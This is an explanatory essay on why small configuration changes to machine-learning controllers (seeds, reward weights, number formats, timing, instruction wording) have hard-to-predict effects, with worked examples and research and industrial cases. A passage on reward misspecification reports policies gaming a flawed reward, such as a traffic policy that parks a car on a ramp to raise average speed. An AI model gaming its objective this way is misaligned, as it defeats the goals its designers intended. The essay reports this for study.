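# Why small configuration changes to machine-learning controllers have effects that are hard to predict

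## Learned controllers and the changes engineers make to them

A controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses the next action. Examples include a thermostat and the software that keeps a car in its lane. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes what the controller measures next. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand as rules or formulas. Now they sometimes use machine learning to produce part of the controller. A computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the controller does well on recorded or simulated data.

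Engineers usually change a controller once it is running. They retrain it on new data, move it to a cheaper chip, run it more often, or replace a sensor. A configuration change is any deliberate change of this sort that leaves the system's purpose the same. Engineers often cannot predict what even a minor configuration change will do to a learned controller, and two different properties could explain why. Sensitivity is how much behaviour changes for a given size of configuration change. Opacity is the lack of a description of the controller from which people can work out its behaviour in advance. A controller can have either property without the other, as even a loop with a single adjustable number can show.

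### A controller with one number in it

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, say the temperature of a chemical reactor that heats itself. Left alone, the deviation grows by a fifth at every time step. The controller can push back with an action u, so that

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

The simplest sensible rule, u = -kx, pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, with the setting k chosen by an engineer. Putting the rule into the equation gives x(t+1) = (1.2 - k)x(t), so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 - k. The loop is called stable if the deviation shrinks toward zero, which happens exactly when that factor is between -1 and 1, or k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

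With k = 0.25 the factor is 0.95, and a deviation of one degree shrinks to about 0.08 degrees after fifty steps. With k = 0.15 the factor is 1.05, and the same deviation grows to about 11.5 degrees. Lowering k by the same amount from 1.1 to 1.0 moves the factor from 0.1 to 0.2, but hardly anyone would notice, since the deviation all but vanishes within a few steps either way. The loop is therefore very sensitive to changes in k near k = 0.2 and barely sensitive near k = 1, so it makes little sense to call the controller sensitive without giving the value of k.

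None of this is opaque. Anyone who has the formula can find the threshold with a pencil before touching the reactor.

Calculating by hand still requires an accurate model of the plant. If the deviation actually grows by 30 percent per step rather than 20, the lower threshold rises to 0.3, and k = 0.25 fails even though every calculation was correct. To operators, surprises caused by a wrong plant model look the same as those caused by an opaque controller, and they are as much a problem for hand-written controllers as for learned ones.

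### From a formula to a neural network

A neural network is a longer formula, assembled from one repeated part. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with an offset, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Units sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as inputs. With one layer between input and output, the whole controller is

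h = ReLU(Wx + b), u = Vh + c,

where x now lists all the measurements, u is the action, and training adjusts every number in W, b, V and c. (All of these count as weights here, offsets included.) Without the ReLU the layers would collapse into a single linear formula, no more interesting than -kx. With it, every unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear formula; when the state moves far enough to switch one of them, a different linear formula takes over. A network with n such units has up to 2^n on-off patterns, although the inputs usually reach only some of them.

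The reactor controller fits into this form with two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x):

u = -k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(-x).

When k₁ and k₂ are equal, this is the same as the old rule. If k₁ stays at 0.25 and k₂ is lowered to 0.15, deviations above the target still shrink by 5 percent per step, but deviations below it grow by 5 percent. An engineer who started every test above the target would find nothing wrong. The fault is easy to see here because there are only two output weights, but nobody can find it by reading the weights of a network that has a million of them.

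Small changes to a large network are not always dangerous. Many learned controllers choose from a short list of actions by scoring each one. If the controller simply takes the action with the highest score, a slight shift in the weights changes the scores but very often leaves the same action on top. The network can therefore be insensitive to small changes for most inputs, even when its workings are very hard to understand.

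A rule that maps a measured state to an action is a policy, and there are two main ways to train a network into one. In imitation learning, engineers collect examples of situations together with the action an expert took in each. The training program then nudges the weights, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the gap between the network's action and the expert's. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right action. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function written by the engineers gives each step a score; training nudges the weights so as to raise the return, the total score over a run. Commonly the program also discounts later rewards, so that it maximises

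r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The engineers choose γ and the reward function. The weights are whatever training arrives at.

Learning can also produce a formula rather than a neural network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Meta tuned the program that places bids in its advertising auctions. To illustrate the method, the survey uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard formula that reacts to the present error and the accumulated past error, with one readable number for each. Meta's deployed formula has about two dozen such numbers. Large networks helped choose them and were discarded after training. Although an advertising auction is not a physical plant, the case shows that opacity comes from the form of the finished controller, not from a computer having found its numbers.

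### Where learned policies already act

Claims about how widely AI controls physical infrastructure need some care. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and became exposed to cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace staff over time, which would leave fewer people able to step in. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industry is adopting AI faster than it monitors the systems involved. He runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring.

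"Managing a grid" can mean forecasting demand for a human dispatcher or setting a generator's output, and only the latter involves a controller in the sense used here. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes uses ranging from analytics dashboards to real-time load management. There is much less research on learned policies that directly control equipment than the talk of rapid adoption might suggest. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies of reinforcement learning in that field were done only in simulation. Some cases of learned policies controlling real equipment are nevertheless well described.

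One learned controller has run for more than four years at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators on one column used to adjust two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not been able to do this, partly because of the weather. ENEOS Materials and the automation company Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on it. For six months, operators read the policy's suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The policy then set the valves itself, first for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and later through a year in which the outside temperature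 varied by about 40°C. Steam use fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption.

These accounts all come from the supplier, its customer and a trade magazine whose coverage the supplier sponsored, so the figures deserve some caution. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The policy was working well, but experienced people still could not anticipate its actions. This hints at opacity in learned policies generally, since Yokogawa does not describe this one as a neural network.

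Lademann and colleagues describe a learned policy that replaced a rule-based controller in the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The policy switches two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. In a simulated run of 90 days, its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rules. Over three days in the real building, it cost slightly more than the rules (8.6 cents against 8.3), and the measured shortfall below the target temperature was larger (3.5 degrees against 1.1). The exact gap means little, because three days is short and the two real runs began from different storage temperatures. But the policy's worse performance in the real building is hard to dismiss, because the team had calibrated its simulator against the real plant to within about 6 percent on energy use.

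In both the simulator and the building, the policy also kept the heat store constantly switching between charging and discharging, and it never used the second power unit. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to three causes acting together: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term cost, and the discount factor undervalued the future. They report no experiment that separates the three, so even after seeing the behaviour, they could not say how much each had contributed. This modestly supports the opacity claim. Retraining with one cause removed at a time might well settle the question, but it would take more computing time.

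Some learned controllers drive cars on public roads. The US company comma.ai sells a device that owners fit to their own cars, and its open-source software, openpilot, then controls steering and speed. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe how comma.ai trains the driving policy. A large network, the "world model", first learns from 2.5 million minutes of driving video to generate what the cameras would show after a steering or pedal action. A much smaller network then drives in this generated video and learns to predict the actions that the world model outputs, which amounts to imitation learning with the world model as the expert.

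Earlier versions had trained in a hand-coded simulator that could reproduce only small departures in speed, and the resulting policies did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. The developers understood why, replaced the simulator, and report that the new policy picks its speed with much more confidence. The engineers foresaw the direction in which a large change to training would shift behaviour, so learned controllers are not entirely unpredictable.

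### What engineers change

Configuration changes come in several kinds, and they reach the controller by different routes.

- Retraining replaces the weights. After a maintenance shutdown in April 2022, the Yokkaichi column started up with a new version of its policy, which Yokogawa had revised using operating data from the first one. The staff there are now working on another version and say that they can go straight back to the present one if it disappoints.
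- Training settings shape the weights indirectly. The Darmstadt policy acts every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. Take a discount factor of 0.99, purely as an illustration: a reward one day ahead then counts for 0.99^480, or less than 1 percent of its face value. At 0.999 it counts for about 62 percent. A change in the third decimal place decides whether tomorrow's electricity price matters to training at all.
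- Number format concerns how the computer stores the weights. Quantisation, which means using fewer bits per number, saves memory and time at the cost of rounding. If the reactor controller has k = 0.24 and the chip keeps one decimal place, k becomes 0.2, the factor becomes exactly 1, and deviations never die out.
- Timing covers how often the controller acts and how stale its measurements are. It also interferes with other settings. Suppose the Darmstadt engineers retrained their policy to act every 60 seconds and left the discount factor at 0.999. A day would now contain 1,440 steps, and tomorrow's reward would drop from 62 percent of its value to 24, although nobody had touched the discount factor.
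- Sensor placement alters what the numbers mean. Each Darmstadt heat store has three thermometers, at the bottom, middle and top, and the water inside forms layers of different temperature. Move the middle thermometer half a metre and the policy receives a different number for the same tank of water. The limits that trigger the factory's backup rules use the middle reading of the buffer store too.
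- Written instructions steer any component that contains a language model. OpenMined lists decision-support tools made of several AI agents among the newer purchases of infrastructure operators. Where such a tool runs on a language model, an engineer might change "recommend cutting supply only as a last resort" to "recommend cutting supply when reserves are low", and the configuration has changed without a single number moving.

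Calling any of these changes small is awkward, because sensitivity compares a change in behaviour with the size of the change that caused it, and these kinds of change share no unit of size. Engineers can measure how far a weight has moved or how many bits a number format has lost, but a reworded instruction or a new simulator has no obvious size. In practice, "small" often means that the change took little effort or looked harmless in review, neither of which measures how much the controller has changed mathematically.

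### A forecast of failure

The worry about small changes reached a wide audience through Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a press release of 12 February in which the consultancy predicts such a shutdown by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster compares modern AI models to black boxes and says that even developers "cannot always predict how small configuration changes will impact" a model's behaviour. He suggests that the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner advises operators to install an override switch for authorised staff, among other precautions.

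This is a consultancy's prediction, and the release includes no data, method or probability for it. Nor does the release define how much of a country's infrastructure would have to stop, or for how long, for the forecast to come true. The prediction is therefore very weak evidence about how learned controllers behave. Voster's remark about developers is more modest than the headline and far easier to defend.

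A misplaced decimal point can wreck even a controller that a student could analyse completely. In the reactor controller, k should be 0.25. If someone types 0.025, the loop multiplies the deviation by 1.175 at every step, and the reactor runs away. If they type 2.5, the factor is -1.3, and the temperature swings from one side of the target to the other, further each time. The danger here is sensitivity rather than opacity. Engineers faced it long before neural networks, and range checks on the input field catch many of these errors. Opacity matters when the engineer intended the new value and it passed review, but its consequences still came as a surprise.

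Gartner's own example, in which a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions, is hypothetical and could belong to either sort. Real incidents with learned controllers are on record, but they are hard to trace to a configuration change. In September 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports the regulator's early view that the software "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Comma.ai told the regulator that the device in one of the fatal crashes appeared to be running third-party software. If so, someone had changed the configuration, but nothing published so far links the crash to that change.

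Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, comes closer to the pattern. Its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses, and reports of this continued after the company issued a software fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that regulators are now examining whether the fix worked, in a case that covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. Engineers made the change with one narrow aim, and its effect on the road is in dispute months into the affair. However, a software fix can be a retrained network or a rewritten rule, and the case would be evidence about the opacity of learned controllers only if Waymo had retrained a network.

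## How a changed training setting produces a different controller

Retraining a controller means running a search again. The search begins with weights that a random number generator fills in. An integer called the seed fixes what the generator produces, and with it the other chance events of training, such as which exploratory actions the policy tries. The training program then repeats one step many thousands of times:

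new weights = old weights + α × (the direction that raises the return).

The learning rate α sets the size of each training step. If an engineer raises it from 0.0003 to 0.0004, the first step becomes a third larger, which hardly changes the resulting policy. In reinforcement learning, though, the policy collects its own training data. A slightly different policy visits slightly different states, so the program computes the second step from different data, and the difference carries over into the third.

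The two runs can end with different weights because a neural network has many sets of weights that earn a high return. Some differences between these sets have no effect, such as swapping two units in a layer along with their weights. Others can change how the controller behaves. In the reactor controller, k₁ governs deviations above the target and k₂ governs those below it. Suppose each training episode starts above the target and never crosses it. ReLU(-x) is then always zero, so training never changes k₂ from the value the seed gave it. With a seed that sets k₂ to 0.5, the reactor recovers from a cold spell, but with one that sets it to 0.1, any deviation below the target grows by 10 percent per step. The two controllers can have the same k₁ and the same training score.

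A very small change can make two training runs produce different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both further with the same data and randomness. At the very start of training, slightly changing a single weight reliably led to a different solution with similar accuracy. To check that the solutions differed, they blended the two finished networks' weights, and the resulting network made larger errors than either. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, although more of this earlier training sometimes made language models less stable.

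The experiment used image and language models rather than controllers, but it is clearer evidence of sensitivity than a changed seed would be. Changing a seed from 42 to 43 replaces every starting weight, because the numerical difference between seeds is unrelated to how much the weights differ.

Training results vary between seeds even without hidden noise in the computer. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulation toolkit that makes training exactly repeatable. On a hovering task, five runs with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds gave curves that spread widely. An engineer can therefore reproduce an old run exactly but can't know what a new seed will give without running it.

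### When the reward itself changes

Changing a reward weight changes the goal of the training search, while changing a seed or a learning rate changes only how the search proceeds. Suppose a vehicle controller can learn one of two behaviours. Behaviour A has speed 10 and risk 4, and behaviour B has speed 7 and risk 1. The score is speed minus c times risk, where c is the reward weight an engineer chooses.

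| c | Score of A (10 - 4c) | Score of B (7 - c) | Best choice | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.00 | 6.50 | A | 4 |
| 0.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 | A | 4 |
| 1.01 | 5.96 | 5.99 | B | 1 |
| 1.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 | B | 1 |

The scores are equal at c = 1. Moving c from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts the risk from 4 to 1, while the best available score falls only from 6.04 to 5.99. An engineer who watched only the score would think almost nothing had changed. Moving c from 0.50 to 0.99, a change more than twenty times as large, does not affect the behaviour at all.

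The same thing holds far beyond two behaviours, as Xu proved in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Let Q(s, a) be the highest discounted return that any policy can expect after taking action a in state s. If an engineer replaces reward function R₁ with R₂, then

max |Q₁ - Q₂| ≤ max |R₁ - R₂| / (1 - γ).

Q changes smoothly with the reward, although with γ = 0.99 the bound allows Q to change up to 100 times as much as the reward. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q, so where two actions are tied, a small change in the reward can switch which one it takes. Xu wrote with language models in mind, but the proof covers any decision problem that meets fairly mild continuity conditions.

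Such jumps may be rare. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must outrun a treadmill to reach a reward. A small increase in the treadmill's speed doesn't affect the best policy if the agent is much faster, but changes it abruptly if the agent is only just faster. This threshold depends on the system being controlled, so a small error in the simulator could have the same effect as a small change to the reward.

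Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions more randomly, removes the jump. With the usual form of the bonus at weight 1, the vehicle would pick A about 50.7 percent of the time at c = 0.99 and 49.3 percent at c = 1.01, so its average risk would fall from 2.52 to 2.48. But the controller then chooses partly at random, so even at c = 2, where B is plainly better, it would still pick A about one time in twenty.

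Like the reactor controller near k = 0.2, the vehicle is sensitive to small changes near c = 1, but their effects can still be predicted. In real training, however, engineers have no ready list of behaviours to compare. They write a reward function and find out afterwards which behaviours it favours.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: steering some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a "true" reward and one or more flawed substitutes, nine substitutes in all. They trained policies on the substitutes and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and in some tasks the amount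 of training, how fine-grained the actions were, or the quality of the observations. They did not sweep a reward weight such as c.

Larger networks did worse on the true reward with five of the nine substitutes, and with four of those, performance dropped abruptly. In one traffic task, the true reward was based on average commuting time and the substitute on average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently, because the many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and restrictions low but did political damage that the substitute did not measure.

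Four of the substitute rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, which makes them the study's closest match to a badly chosen c. Only one of the four, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led to a worse true reward as networks grew. This suggests that a wrong reward weight is often harmless, as does most of the table above. The abrupt shifts support the sensitivity claim, but Pan and colleagues trained networks of a limited number of sizes, so nobody knows how small an increase in size would have changed the behaviour at the threshold.

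The study also bears on opacity, because the trend among smaller networks gave little warning of the shift. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task. The parked car is easy to understand in hindsight. A careful engineer might have predicted it from the reward function, but could not have worked out the network size at which it would appear.

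### Equal on the test, different in use

The two reactor controllers that differed only in k₂ are a small example of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the seed, determine which of these models the engineers get.

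D'Amour and colleagues begin *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* with a textbook model of an epidemic that has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the length of the infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β - 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and they fit the first weeks equally well. But in the model, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 percent in the second. The model is simple enough to make the remedy easy to see, which is to measure D in patients.

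The ambiguity is harder to find in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They then trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

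None of these models is a controller. The nearest equivalent for controllers is in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), which describes several networks trained to imitate the same expert. The paper verifies that the networks behaved identically in the original task, but finds that they differed internally. When conditions changed, a combination of several networks could outperform single ones, which suggests that the internal differences had begun to affect their actions.

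### How large the spread is in reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained a simulated two-legged runner, Half-Cheetah, ten times with the same settings but a different random seed each time, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough that a reader would have taken them for two different algorithms. At the time, researchers commonly reported averages over five runs or fewer.

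Changing a training setting can greatly change how well a controller performs. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy, scored about 2,200 on Half-Cheetah when its neural network had two layers of 64 units, but about -1,200 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. They also multiplied every reward by a constant while training with another algorithm, DDPG. In theory this should be harmless because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, but in one experiment DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01.

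The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained policies with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They measured spread as the gap between the best and worst runs, after excluding the top and bottom 5 percent, and expressed it as a percentage of the possible range of scores. They compared four algorithms on 21 tasks where all four could learn something. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, the average spread was 33 percent for PPO, 25 for SAC, 17 for TD-MPC2 and 11 for TD-MPC. The two TD-MPC algorithms learn a model of the plant and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The newer one, TD-MPC2, has the wider spread.

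An average spread of 33 percent can hide outright failures. When the task was to swing up a pendulum, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed, while most of the others did well. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, narrowed the spread for PPO but did little for SAC. Even TD-MPC's spread of 11 percent is more than double the 5 percent that Tanaka and Mahmood consider reasonable, based on ordinary image classifiers. A small spread also does not guarantee good performance, since TD-MPC did badly in nearly all of its runs on 17 of the 48 tasks in one of the two suites.

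A change that reduces one kind of sensitivity can increase another. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a different family of normalisation methods improved performance but made the outcome depend more on the other settings.

Changing a policy's training settings usually affects its score more than changing the seed. This was true for 92 percent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 160,000 policies trained from fixed recordings, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Most algorithms responded mainly to one, two or three settings, but which ones often changed from one dataset to the next. Engineers with experience of one plant may therefore not know which setting to be careful with on another.

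Two other recent papers support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. In a simulated cyber-defence task, *SoK* (2026) found that changing PPO's learning rate, discount factor or update limit, one at a time, gave drastically different performance. Two of the variants were still improving when training stopped, so some of the gap may come from stopping too early. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) reports a test on 160 unstable control problems whose best possible score is known. The variance of the shortfall from that score differed by a factor of about 2.6 between Adam, the standard rule for updating weights, and its close relative RAdam. However, each rule was tested on a separate set of 80 problems, so the comparison is valid only if the two sets are similar.

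On some tasks, the seed hardly matters. With the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot learned to insert a plug with success at or near 100 percent under all five seeds. Simulated robots in *Reverse to Advance* (2026) stacked cubes perfectly under all three seeds. On a harder task in the same paper, picking up cylinders, success ranged from 82.5 to 92.5 percent, a difference of four attempts out of 40 that could well be due to chance. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) calls seed variance small for several methods of learning to reach goals from recorded data, but its figures correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in success, which could matter in a factory. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, and engineers can measure it only by training several times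 with different seeds.

### Rewording an instruction

Some robots are now controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network built on a language model that can also process images. It receives camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. Rewording the instruction can change what the robot does as much as retraining the model would.

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) measured this in simulation with two such models, π0 and π0.5. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 percent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". With π0, dropping the word "purple" from an instruction about an eggplant cut success from 69 to 8 percent, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. The developers of that version of π0 had already trained it on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

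Watts and Cui searched for large swings, so these examples are extremes. On tasks from π0.5's final round of training, 44 percent of the pairs of wordings they tried showed a significant swing. On other tasks, 5 percent did, about what chance would produce. The typical effect is also milder. On familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded about 97 percent of the time with the benchmark's own wording and about 94 percent with natural paraphrases. The drop was larger for the weaker π0, which succeeded 36 percent of the time with the original wording and 23 percent when 37 people worded the requests as they liked. The 36 percent figure rests on only one phrase per task.

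Part of the sensitivity to wording follows rules that people can read. Watts and Cui had a language model study thousands of scored phrases and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never saying "dish". Rewriting each instruction by these rules before the robot moved raised π0's success on people's own wordings from 23 to about 28 percent. Other effects don't follow any fixed rule. Calling the eggplant "purple" in the instruction raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

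*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces such failures to the part of the network that produces movements. On ten tasks set in the same scene, that part mishandled what it received after a paraphrase, even though the part that processes language still distinguished the tasks. Replacing one internal signal with its counterpart from the original wording raised success from 60 to 96 percent. This is real progress in understanding these models, although it explains failures that have already happened and does not predict which paraphrase will fail next.

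A model that performs equally well when its instruction is reworded may be ignoring the instruction, which is a worse fault than being sensitive to wording. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that paraphrases changed the success of a model called ACT by well under one percent, and suggests that ACT ignores the instruction altogether. The models in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) kept producing the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with garbled text, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that models tended to disregard language.

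*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares two ways of testing robustness to wording and finds that their results disagree, so the score also depends heavily on how the testers reworded the instructions. All of this research concerns robots handling household objects, mostly in simulation. It is unknown how far the findings carry over to a language model that advises grid operators.

### What averaging can do for one network

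Tuning the settings properly and training with many seeds makes the typical result repeatable. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends averaging over more runs for this reason. If single runs have standard deviation s, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n, so the standard error with a hundred runs is a tenth of what it is with one. Omi and colleagues found that among the best quarter of the settings they tried, changing the settings moved the score no more than changing the seed did, and that 25 to 50 tuning attempts were usually enough to find good settings.

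Averaging over many runs settles which algorithm is better on average, but a factory installs only one network. More runs shrink the standard error of the average, s/√n, but not s, the spread between individual runs. Tanaka and Mahmood criticize the usual way of reporting results on these grounds. After a hundred runs on the pendulum, an engineer knows that about 30 percent of runs fail, give or take nine percentage points, but still can't tell whether the next network will swing the pendulum up. *Let's Play Again* (2019) made this distinction early by studying how much the scores of individual trained models vary rather than how well an algorithm does on average.

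A better option than averaging is to train several networks, test each one, and install the best. If each run independently has a 30 percent chance of failing, all five runs in a set of five will fail about once in 400 times. The installed network keeps its weights until somebody retrains it, so the seed causes no further harm. This largely solves the seed problem for failures that show up in a test, but the engineer has to repeat the selection after every retraining.

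Choosing the controller with the highest test score does not help with differences that the test cannot detect. The retinal models would all have passed a test that used only the familiar cameras. If the reactor's engineers started every test above the target, they could train a thousand controllers and install the one with the highest score, but the seed would still determine k₂.

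## How feedback makes a small difference grow

Two policies can choose nearly the same action in every state and still drive a plant to very different states. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, so the policies act on different measurements at the next step, and the gap between the two runs carries forward. A short calculation gives an upper bound on that gap.

Let F be the rule that gives the next state when the old policy runs the plant, and let G be the same rule for the new policy. Suppose that, from any one state, the two policies lead to next states no more than e apart. Suppose also that under the old policy, two runs a distance d apart are at most L × d apart one step later. If the old policy has brought the plant to state x and the new one has brought it to y, the next gap is

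|F(x) - G(y)| ≤ |F(x) - F(y)| + |F(y) - G(y)| ≤ L|x - y| + e.

Each step therefore multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds at most e. When both runs start from the same state, the gap after T steps is at most

e + eL + eL² + ... + eL^(T-1) = e(L^T - 1)/(L - 1),

or eT when L is exactly 1. With e = 0.01, the limits are:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
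| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The reactor can reach these limits exactly. Suppose a badly calibrated valve adds 0.01 degrees too much at every step. With k = 0.1, the loop multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, and after fifty steps the valve has shifted the temperature by 11.6 degrees. With k = 0.3, the factor is 0.9, and the same valve never shifts the temperature by more than 0.1 degrees.

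In most plants the actual gap is smaller than the limit. Differences in different directions partly cancel, L describes the worst state rather than the usual one, and physical stops such as a fully open valve end the growth. A large limit therefore means only that the gap could become large, though a small limit does guarantee that it stays small.

Engineers often compare a new policy with an old one by feeding both the same recorded measurements and comparing their actions. This gives an estimate of e but no information about L.

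### Neighbouring updates to a walking robot

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. They trained networks to imitate an expert policy that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, and they made the task as easy as they could. The simulator and the expert were deterministic, the networks had 900 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to learn from, and the standard imitator was larger than the expert's own network. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a few randomly chosen examples, here 32, so each update contains some noise.

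The one-step error, the gap between the imitator's actions and the expert's on recorded states, fell smoothly during training, but the return fluctuated. Over a stretch in which the policy was tested after every update, the return swung by more than half of its maximum, while the one-step error moved by less than 1 percent of its range.

Block and colleagues then took the network's weights at two moments in training and moved them in tiny steps along two directions that training might have taken. This gave a grid of about 40,000 policies for each moment. They ran every policy from the same 20 starting positions. Good and bad walkers lay side by side on the grid, although the one-step error changed almost linearly across it.

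Reducing the noise in the updates, with larger batches of examples or a learning rate that fell faster, helped reduce the swings. Across 278 variations of the experiment, fixes for other possible causes did not remove them, including larger networks, different types of network, and the usual methods against overfitting. Even an unlimited supply of fresh expert data left them in place. This fits the growth bound well, because the noise adds a small e at every update and the walking robot amplifies it.

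Deviations can grow faster than a fixed e would suggest, because a changed policy may also respond differently to them. If a loop's factor is exactly 1 and a new policy's response is off by 0.01 for every unit of deviation, the factor becomes 1.01, and a deviation grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. A recording in which the expert keeps deviations tiny would hardly show the fault. Block and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the lost return grows exponentially with the number of steps while the one-step error stays small.

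Their most effective remedy was to average the weights over training. Alongside the network in training, the program keeps a second copy and updates it by

average = (1 - a) × old average + a × newest weights,

where a is a small number. Engineers then deploy the average. To measure the effect, they took the range of the return over the middle half of training, as a share of the expert's return. Averaging cut it from 19 to 3 percent for the standard network and from 56 to 10 percent for a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

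Averaging works because noise pushes the weights to either side of a good value. Suppose a robot can walk only if a certain weight is within 0.5 of its best value, and noise spreads that weight around the best value with a standard deviation of 1. After a single update, the robot cannot walk about 62 percent of the time. Averaging the weight over 25 independent updates reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, and the robot then cannot walk only about 1 percent of the time. Real updates are not independent, so averaging helps less in practice.

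Engineers can misconfigure the remedy, averaging, by updating the average too rarely. When the program updated it only once every 50 training steps, the standard network ended with 41 percent of the expert's return. Averaging also did little for some of the smallest networks.

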